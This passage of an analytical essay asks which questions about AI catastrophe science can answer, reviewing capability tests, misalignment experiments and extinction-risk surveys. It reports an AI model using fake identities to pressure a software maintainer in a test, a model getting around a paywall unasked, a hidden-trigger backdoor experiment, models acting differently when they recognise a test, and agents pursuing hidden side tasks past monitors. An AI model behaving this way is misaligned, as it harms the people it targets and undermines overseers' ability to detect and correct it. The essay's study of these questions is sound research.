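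Capability tests can also rule out particular routes to catastrophe. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because it relied on a survey with too few respondents and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still accepted the conclusion, because later tests indicated that the model was not capable of such research and nobody had publicly reported it automating a whole field. This finding is close to a scientific answer about one route to catastrophe, but it covers only that model and weaker ones.

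### How they behave in tests

A system that can do harm may never try to. Researchers study whether models would try by putting them in situations where they could misbehave and counting how often they do, or by changing their training and seeing how this affects their behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes a well-known experiment of the latter kind. "Misaligned" here means acting against what people want from the system. The researchers took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and trained it further on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile. In some, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. On a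 broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model gave such answers about 6 percent of the time.

In another test, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user said it was for a computer security class. The hostile answers disappeared. So the faulty code alone did not cause the change, and whether the examples looked malicious seems to have mattered.

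The work by Betley and colleagues is ordinary experimental science, with a control group, and other laboratories can repeat it. It does not show that normal training makes models hostile, because the researchers had to train on bad examples to get the effect. They also mostly measured the model's answers, which can be a poor guide to its behavior.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, showed how large that gap can be. In July 2026, during the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute reported in October that when it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. But when the institute asked the model separately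 about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so someone who had only asked it questions would have got the wrong impression of how it behaves.

### How the boundary moved

None of these experiments was possible in 2019. The best models could manage only tasks that take a person two seconds, and Kwa and colleagues later had to write 66 very short tasks to place the early models on their scale. Nobody could have observed an AI system pressuring a software maintainer, because no system could have written the messages. People who worried about such behaviour had to argue from general principles about what a capable agent would do.

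Six or seven years later, experimenters can study both what AI systems can do and how they behave in tests. The boundary of what science can answer moved much faster than it did for radiation, where epidemiologists had to follow 300,000 workers for decades. An AI researcher can run the same model thousands of times in an afternoon, alter its training and run it again. The distinction Brooks wanted between "never" and "not yet" matters even more here, because a question about how a capable AI system would behave would have looked hopelessly trans-scientific by 1972 standards, when the main obstacle was that no such system existed.

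Questions about AI can also become harder to test over time. METR could measure a two-hour time horizon in 2025 more confidently than a 20-hour one in the spring of 2026, because it had few tasks that long and paying people to complete them is expensive. When developers decline to take part in a trial, it becomes harder to measure how much AI helps them. Nuclear engineers did not have this problem, since improving a reactor does not make it harder to measure.

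### From tests to real use

Anyone using these results to predict a catastrophe has to extrapolate twice, from tests to situations with real stakes and from present systems to stronger ones.

For ability, at least, some data compare test results with ordinary use. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents had completed an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. With the value of β used above, METR's curve would give a model with a 12-hour horizon a 77 percent chance of completing a three-hour task, and OpenAI's models in October were probably better than such a model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) similarly finds that, at 80 percent reliability, task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models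 manage in the company's own work, and 41 times as long as those at Google.

Part of the gap may arise because METR based its scale mostly on the times of contractors who were new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems, so a task that takes an OpenAI employee three hours might take 15 hours or more on METR's scale. If so, Naam is right that the charts overstate what AI can do in a company, but the models may not be much worse at work than in tests. Either way, scientists can study this gap by counting.

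Behaviour in real use is harder to observe, because nobody grades what the model does. Some cases still come to light. Bot Mutiny relays an Axios report that Claude, during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, got around a paywall to fetch vote counts from the state of Georgia without being asked to. Anthropic says that the data were totals and that the model did not access individual voters' records. Such a case shows that this behaviour happens outside tests. To estimate how often, someone would have to search a random sample of real use and be able to recognise misconduct in it.

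An AI system may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that does not arise in Weinberg's examples, such as experiments on mutation in mice. The UK AI Security Institute has found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were in a test. The models may have improved, or they may have become better at recognizing tests, and researchers cannot tell which from the lower attack rate alone.

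Betley and colleagues trained a version of their model to write insecure code only when a particular tag appeared in the user's message. The model then gave hostile answers about half the time when the tag was present, but less than 0.1 percent of the time when it was absent. A tester who did not know about the tag could have run thousands of questions and declared the model safe. The experiment shows that a model can behave this way, but nobody knows whether ordinary training ever produces one that responds to signs of real use as this model responded to the tag.

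When the stakes are very high, a realistic test would itself be dangerous. No responsible experimenter would give an AI system real control of a national power grid to find out whether it would abuse that control. A simulated grid is safe, but more capable systems are likely to be better at recognising a simulation. Researchers could make tests harder to distinguish from real use, for example by building them from records of real work. They could also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. Either would improve the evidence, but the stakes in the test would still differ from those in real use.

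Extrapolation to stronger systems is easier to check, at least one model at a time. Researchers can write down what they expect of the next model and compare their predictions with its behaviour when it arrives a few months later. If such predictions held across several generations, it would be reasonable to trust them more for the next. A sudden change in behaviour at some level of ability would still break the pattern, and predictions about a system that people could no longer control would be checked too late to help.

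### Whether people could stop it

The question of whether people could stop a dangerous system is most like the one about the safety rods. Engineers can test a single rod by dropping it, and developers can test a single safeguard by trying to get past it.

In an experiment described in METR's February report, an AI agent worked on an ordinary software task and sometimes pursued another task as well, while a second model reviewed its actions and tried to flag the times it did. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. Like the oversight games of Engels and colleagues, this kind of test lets a developer compare safeguards and see how they weaken as the agent improves.

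Researchers have also attacked a safeguard that was in daily use. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July 2026. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

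The break-in is more informative than a failed attempt would have been, because one success proves that a safeguard can fail. A failed attempt would have shown only that these people did not find a way in within three weeks. A team of researchers may be a fair substitute for an AI system of roughly their own ability, but not for one that finds weaknesses no person would. The exercise therefore provides less evidence about a system the further its abilities exceed theirs.

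Besides software, stopping a system requires someone to notice the problem, believe it, and have the authority to shut down something that may be earning a lot of money. Companies could rehearse this as hospitals rehearse a power cut, and time how long it takes. A rehearsal would show whether the procedure works when everyone follows it, but it would be weak evidence about whether executives would order a shutdown on an ambiguous warning, at a cost of billions, while a competitor carried on.

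### What companies and states will choose

That decision falls under the second of Weinberg's three senses because it depends on particular people, as Khrushchev's choices in the Cuban missile crisis did. Weinberg thought the same difficulty arises when many people's actions combine in a way that happens only once.

A few people decide whether a company releases a risky model, but they are responding to rivals, investors, their own staff and perhaps a government. The same is true of a state deciding whether to restrict its own companies when it does not know what another state will do. More computing power does not help much in predicting these decisions, because the missing information is what particular people will decide in a situation they have not faced yet.

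Observers can still learn about the regular part of a company's conduct. How it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer is a factual question, and figures collected over time would show what it gives up when the two compete. METR had planned to check this division at Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. Researchers could also record how often companies delay a release after a bad test result. With enough cases, they might predict quite well what companies will do in the average release.

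The releases that matter most for catastrophe are unlikely to be typical. They will involve the strongest system a company has built, probably with unusual pressure to go ahead. A record of a hundred routine decisions is some evidence of how the company will behave then, just as Khrushchev's earlier conduct gave Kennedy some evidence of what Khrushchev would do. The record would support a credence, but nobody could check it against a frequency observed in similar crises.

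### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of disaster may also change the outcome, because people may act to prevent it. Weinberg noted that engineers have to discuss the simultaneous failure of all a reactor's safety systems to design against it, and that this discussion had left American reactors "loaded down" with safety equipment. If the equipment worked, the engineers made the accident less likely by taking it seriously.

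According to Kwa and colleagues, many leading AI developers have built this kind of response into their plans by committing to use measurements of what their models can do to decide which safeguards they need. A measurement that suggests danger should therefore reduce the danger. It could also increase it, if a company hurries after reading about a rival's rapid progress. The headline of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) indicates that METR's estimate that Anthropic was moving twice as fast came out amid calls for a slowdown. The estimate could have encouraged either caution or haste.

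When governments respond to a forecast, there may be no accurate number to publish. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 percent if governments do nothing and 5 percent if they impose strict controls, and that they will impose controls only if the best forecast is above 10 percent. Any published forecast above 10 percent then lowers the true chance to 5 percent, and any forecast of 10 percent or less leaves it at 20 percent.

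A gradual response causes less trouble. If the chance starts at 20 percent and each percentage point in the forecast leads to enough precaution to lower it by half a point, a forecast of 13.3 percent is correct, because 20 − 13.3/2 is about 13.3. But to find that number, the forecasters have to know how governments will respond, which again means predicting decisions.

They can avoid this by publishing both figures, 20 percent without controls and 5 percent with them. Such a forecast stays true whatever governments do, and it has the same form as Weinberg's scientific question about the rods, since both concern what would follow if a given event happened. It is still hard to check because governments will either impose the controls or not, so only one of the two figures can ever be tested. If they impose the controls and no catastrophe follows, that alone won't show whether the warning was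 mistaken or was heeded in time.

The five questions therefore range from those researchers already answer by experiment to those for which they can offer little more than a subjective probability.

| Question | Kind of question | Present evidence | What would extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can AI systems do? | Scientific, where people can time the task and check the answer | Time horizons up from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 12 hours in early 2026; progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before | Longer and less tidy tasks; more randomised trials |
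| How do they behave in tests? | Scientific | Hostile answers after training on insecure code, with controls; replays of the Mythos 5 attack | Tests of actions as well as answers, on models with ordinary training |
| Does that behaviour carry over? | Scientific for ordinary use and the next model; trans-scientific for the highest stakes | Lower success in OpenAI's own work than on benchmarks; isolated cases of misconduct in real use | Random samples of real use; written predictions for each new model; ways to detect test recognition |
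| Could people stop a system that went wrong? | Scientific for a given safeguard and system; trans-scientific for systems far more capable than the testers | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | Regular attacks on safeguards by outsiders; shutdown rehearsals |
| What will companies and states choose to do? | Trans-scientific for single decisions; partly scientific for average conduct | Scattered observations of what companies do and disclose | Records of past release decisions; outside checks on how companies divide computing power |

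## What the estimates of AI extinction risk rest on

Experiments can answer only parts of the question of AI catastrophe, so anyone who wants a probability for the whole catastrophe has to ask people how likely they think it is. Several groups of researchers have done so with some care since 2022, and their median estimates range from about one in a thousand to one in five.

### The tournament of 2022

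The most elaborate attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions. The other 89 were experts, many of them on a particular threat such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons in teams and tried to persuade one another. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and also accurately predicted what the other participants would forecast.

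The tournament's organisers rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. This method, called reciprocal scoring, assumes that people who think harder get closer to the truth, so the best way to predict the forecasts of others who are working hard is to look for the truth oneself. If there is little evidence to find, participants may do better by guessing at one another's habits. Those who were best at predicting others gave lower estimates of every risk. Their scores may not support the lower figures, however, because the superforecasters earned their higher scores mostly by predicting other superforecasters. Members of a small community who have discussed forecasts for years could do that without knowing more about AI.

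The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Extinction here means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. For an AI catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, the median was 12 percent among the experts and 2.13 percent among the superforecasters. The experts disagreed among themselves even more than the two groups disagreed with each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that a quarter of the experts put extinction at 12 percent or higher and another quarter at 0.25 percent or lower.

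The teams' notes partly explain the gap between the estimates for catastrophe and extinction. Many participants thought killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and another doubted that an AI system would bother to search every small island and jungle village.

Doubts about AI progress explain only a little of the gap between the groups. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that cheap AI able to replace human labour exists by 2070. The median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2 to 6 percent among the experts. This reduced the experts' median from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

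The groups also differed in ways unrelated to knowledge of AI. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement regard extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

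### Nearly three thousand researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed far more people, but for only about 15 minutes each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Of those contacted, 15 percent (2,778 researchers) answered in October 2023.

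Each respondent got one of three questions at random. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 percent. The second added "within the next 100 years", and the median was again 5 percent. The third asked for the probability of the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI, and the median was 10 percent.

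These answers are inconsistent as a group, because every case that the third question covers also falls under the first. No single respondent was inconsistent, since each saw only one version. The average was also higher for the narrower question, at 19.4 percent compared with 16.2 for the broader one. With 661 and 1,321 respondents, a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps the mention of losing control made the outcome easier to imagine.

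Wording had a larger effect on answers about timing. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every occupation. Wording affects the public's answers even more. In a study connected with the tournament, college graduates' estimates of existential risk fell from 5 percent to one in 15 million when the question gave examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds. Grace and colleagues suspect that AI researchers are less vulnerable to this because of their quantitative training, but do not rule out a similar effect among them.

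The survey had a 15 percent response rate, and worried researchers might have been more likely to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, says that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95 percent of people who answered one question finished the survey. The peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues adds that most demographic groups responded at similar rates. Grace's best evidence is that people who had thought little or hardly at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 percent.

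That makes it unlikely that a worried minority produced the figure. People who could barely remember thinking about the subject also gave the same answer as the full sample, so the 5 percent is probably based on little analysis.

### The expert panel in 2026

Both studies predate most of the recent progress in AI. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's May and June 2026 answers about catastrophe.

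The institute used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and asked experts for separate forecasts for two futures. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by then, the median is 10 percent. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity had died.

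Even the 10 percent is slightly lower than the 12 percent that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress, although AI advanced faster after 2022 than most forecasters expected. The most likely explanation is that the panel is a different and broader group of experts.

Superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group on every question. On LEAP, they gave a 70 percent chance that a single AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters' median forecast for when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts.

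| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% |
| LEAP, experts, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

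That last question about general intelligence asks people to predict what other panelists will say, so the answers are easy to misread. In its first report on the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute itself presented such predictions as probabilities that a scenario would come true. The discussion below the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records how readers pointed out the error and how the institute revised the report. The blogger titotal explains the error in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

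### Track records

Knowing which group forecasts better would help in choosing between 3 percent and 0.38 percent, but the tournament's organisers had doubts about whether it could show this. Before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

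By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares how the two groups did on those 38. Four concerned AI, and on each, AI did much better than either group had expected.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
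| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Better language models led to all four, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counted as one, they favour the experts by a factor of only two to four. Multiplying the four ratios would raise that factor to about 65, but only if the results were independent.

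The experts on climate technology were also further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple predictions that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

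The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether participants' accuracy was correlated with their views on long-run risks, and found a correlation close to zero for every risk it examined. Accurate forecasters of AI progress can also be very worried. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly right.

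These records settle so little because correctly predicting when AI will win a mathematics medal shows only an understanding of how fast the technology is improving. The tournament has produced no results on whether a much stronger system would try to kill people, or whether anyone could stop it.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why people disagree so much. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

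The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

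The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that, for a typical pair with one person from each side, the answer would narrow the gap by about 5 percent on average, from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points.

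A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a calculation works. Each person says how likely the answer is to be yes, and what they would believe after either answer.

| | Chance of a yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participant | 70% | 24.5% | 19.5% | 23% |
| Sceptic | 30% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.37% |

Each person's present estimate has to be the average of the two later ones, weighted by that person's own chance of a yes. For the worried participant, 0.7 × 24.5 + 0.3 × 19.5 = 23. The gap between the two people is now 22.63 points. It would be 23.5 points after a yes and 19.4 after a no. If one gives both people's forecasts equal weight, the chance of a yes is 50 percent and the expected gap is

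0.5 × 23.5 + 0.5 × 19.4 = 21.45

which is about 5 percent smaller than before.

In this example, a yes slightly widens the gap even though the sceptic's estimate nearly triples, because that estimate starts so low that it rises by less than one percentage point. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the chance that the answer is no and the worried participant lowers their estimate. Measuring the gap in percentage points therefore doesn't show a change of mind that the sceptic would consider large.

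A question can bring the two people in the example closer on average only if they disagree about how likely a yes is. Such questions are hard to find because the two groups expected much the same things in the near future, and both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all mental work by 2100.

The METR question can resolve at any time up to 2030. The sceptics had said that real-world demonstrations would move them more than theoretical arguments. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project in July 2026 is such a demonstration, but it falls short of a finding that a system can copy itself and avoid shutdown. LEAP provides evidence on whether people like these change their minds. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level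 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The superforecasters, who are the more sceptical group, therefore moved further, but the scale measures how important AI will be rather than how dangerous.

Much of the disagreement in 2023 was about when things would go wrong and how badly. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the world by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote.

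The sceptics and the worried participants had in effect based their forecasts on different reference classes, the sets of past cases from which one estimates the frequency of a new event. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. No data could show which choice was right.

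### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this difficulty makes the estimates useless for public policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and none works for AI extinction.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past cases, as a car insurer does. The insurer's estimate depends somewhat on which drivers it compares a customer with, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change the result by only 20 percent or so. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

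If there are no past cases, a forecaster can use a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. People have tried this for AI, for example by estimating how much computing the human brain does and assuming that a general AI would need about as much. Even if that assumption were sound, it couldn't be used to estimate the chance of losing control of such an AI.

This leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is not enough reason to trust it, since a forecaster who had called elections correctly would still not be believed if they announced that aliens will land next year. They also argue that the usual ways of scoring forecasts cannot detect someone who exaggerates very small risks. The logarithmic score, for instance, gives an infinite penalty for assigning a probability of zero to something that then happens, but only a tiny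 one for saying 1 percent when the truth is one in a million. This gives an unsure forecaster a reason to choose the higher number.

They also argue that governments need more than a guess, because governments must justify restrictions to the people burdened by them. They do not object to forecasting human extinction from AI as an academic exercise, and they think forecasts of nearer milestones can be useful for policy.

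### How many forecasts it takes to expose exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim about scoring with an example. Suppose that the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does the same, but says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower than that. The score for each forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. They calculate that F and G would each have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95 percent chance of the better score.

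In their example, however, F and G forecast different events, so one can easily score better by getting more predictable ones. People in a tournament mostly answer the same questions, so that kind of luck cancels out. F and G get identical scores on every event with a true probability above 1 percent, so only rarer events can separate their scores.

The number of questions needed in that case is much smaller. For an event with p below a, F's expected lead over G is

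p ln(p/a) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) ≈ p ln(p/a) + a − p

The average lead per question, m, comes from adding this up over all values of p between 0 and a:

m ≈ ∫₀ᵃ [p ln(p/a) + a − p] dp = −a²/4 + a²/2 = a²/4

The variance, v, comes almost entirely from the rare events that do happen. Each happens with probability p, and F then loses ln(a/p) points to G, so

v ≈ ∫₀ᵃ p [ln(p/a)]² dp = a²/4

After N questions F leads by Nm on average, with a standard deviation of √(Nv). F has a 95 percent chance of being ahead when the average lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

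Nm = 1.645 √(Nv), and therefore N = 1.645² × v/m² = 10.8/a² ≈ 108,000

So roughly 110,000 questions suffice, about a thousandth of the published figure. The estimate of 110,000 is slightly too low because the formula assumes a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when only five or six of the rare events are expected among that many questions. An exact calculation gives about 140,000. For the Brier score, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, the published figure is a trillion, but the same reasoning gives about 80,000.

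Nobody will answer 110,000 questions, and the tournament had 172. But 99 percent of the questions in the example don't help to tell F from G. If the organisers asked only about events with true probabilities below 1 percent, they would need between 1,000 and 1,500 questions. Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. If someone gives a probability of 1 percent to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1 percent were right, there would be only a 5 percent chance that none would happen.

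Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". A patient organiser could find out who exaggerates small risks in general, but would still not know whether those people also exaggerate the risk from AI, which may not be small and may not resemble the other risks. Their argument about the reference class still holds, and it does not depend on the scoring example.

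### The replies

Molly Hickman, who had worked on the institute's study of the 22 participants, replied to the essay soon after it appeared. She argued that everyone makes claims about the future, including people who call a risk negligible, and that putting a number on a claim makes it clear enough for others to examine.

One of her own examples unintentionally supports this. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1 percent. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. These figures contradict one another, because a 1 percent chance of the attack multiplied by a one in a thousand risk after it is one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have found the contradiction if the sceptic had only called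 the risk negligible.

Hickman also argued that estimates help track how opinion changes. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site where she then worked, the estimated chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on February 11, 2022, while newspapers were still publishing opposite predictions. Russia invaded on February 24. Forecasters of that war could draw on earlier wars and on reports of troop movements, so their success is only modest evidence that people could track the danger from AI the same way.

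AI Impacts, like *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that governments cannot avoid guessing. Grace thinks that when there is no trustworthy model, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide. Grace recommends treating the survey as a reason for more careful analysis and warns against acting on its exact numbers.

If the estimates are unreliable, the true risk may also be higher than they suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their essay that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked whether the policies should not also help if the risk is high, and how they could be sure that restrictions on AI are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk. They admit that there are also reasons why forecasters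 might underestimate it, but leave those aside because they think the burden of proof lies on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Their view about who bears the burden of proof gives no reason to think the risk is low.

Their preference for the lower numbers has also become harder to defend. They wrote that if one had to trust any of the figures, it should be the superforecasters', because trained forecasters had done better than subject experts in earlier research. A year later, the tournament's results showed that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that the superforecasters were further off on AI.

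### What such an estimate reports

The tournament's 3 percent is the median answer that 29 AI experts gave in 2022 when asked how likely AI was to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. It is a fairly accurate report of what they believed. Treating it as a measurement of the danger itself would require some reason to think that their beliefs match the danger, as a good forecaster's beliefs match the weather. So far, neither their track records nor their arguments provide such a reason.

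Asking more people does not remove this difficulty. With 2,778 respondents, AI Impacts could estimate quite precisely what AI researchers who answer surveys believe. If those researchers share a mistake about AI, a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of their mistaken belief. Averaging helps when people's errors are independent, and in the tournament the median forecast was much more accurate than most individual forecasts on questions that have resolved. But both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, so their errors were partly shared.

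The surveys are still good evidence about what experts think. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. More than a fringe of the field therefore takes the danger seriously, but the field does not agree on a number.

Forecasts that depend on something observable are more useful, because people can later be held to them. The experts on LEAP gave 2 percent for a world of slow progress and 10 percent for a world of rapid progress, and by the end of 2030 it should be fairly clear which world is closer to the truth. If it is the world of rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute can ask the same experts whether they now believe 10 percent.

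## Value judgements and the disputed line between science and trans-science

Even if every expert agreed that AI had a 10 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity, somebody would still have to decide whether 10 percent is enough to act on. That decision depends on what people value, so on Weinberg's account scientists have no special authority over it. But philosophers have argued since the 1950s that scientists also have to make such decisions during their research. If so, the line between science and trans-science cannot simply separate facts from values, and some critics doubt that the line exists.

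### Rudner and Jeffrey

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because no amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

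Weinberg's mouse experiment involves a choice of this sort, because the number of animals required depends on the confidence level, and he could not have determined by measurement which level to use. An experimenter who mainly fears missing a real harm might accept 60 percent, while one who mainly fears a false alarm would insist on 95 percent.

Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves this. If Compton really set his limit at three in a million, he had answered Rudner's question, but he could not have determined from physics that a risk of three in a million was acceptable and four in a million was not.

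Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The evidence may be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. Whether the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, it makes the wrong decision for one of them. Jeffrey thought it should tell both the probability that the batch is free of active virus and let each weigh the consequences.

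Rudner had expected this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99 percent, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his view does not match scientific practice, since textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without giving their probabilities.

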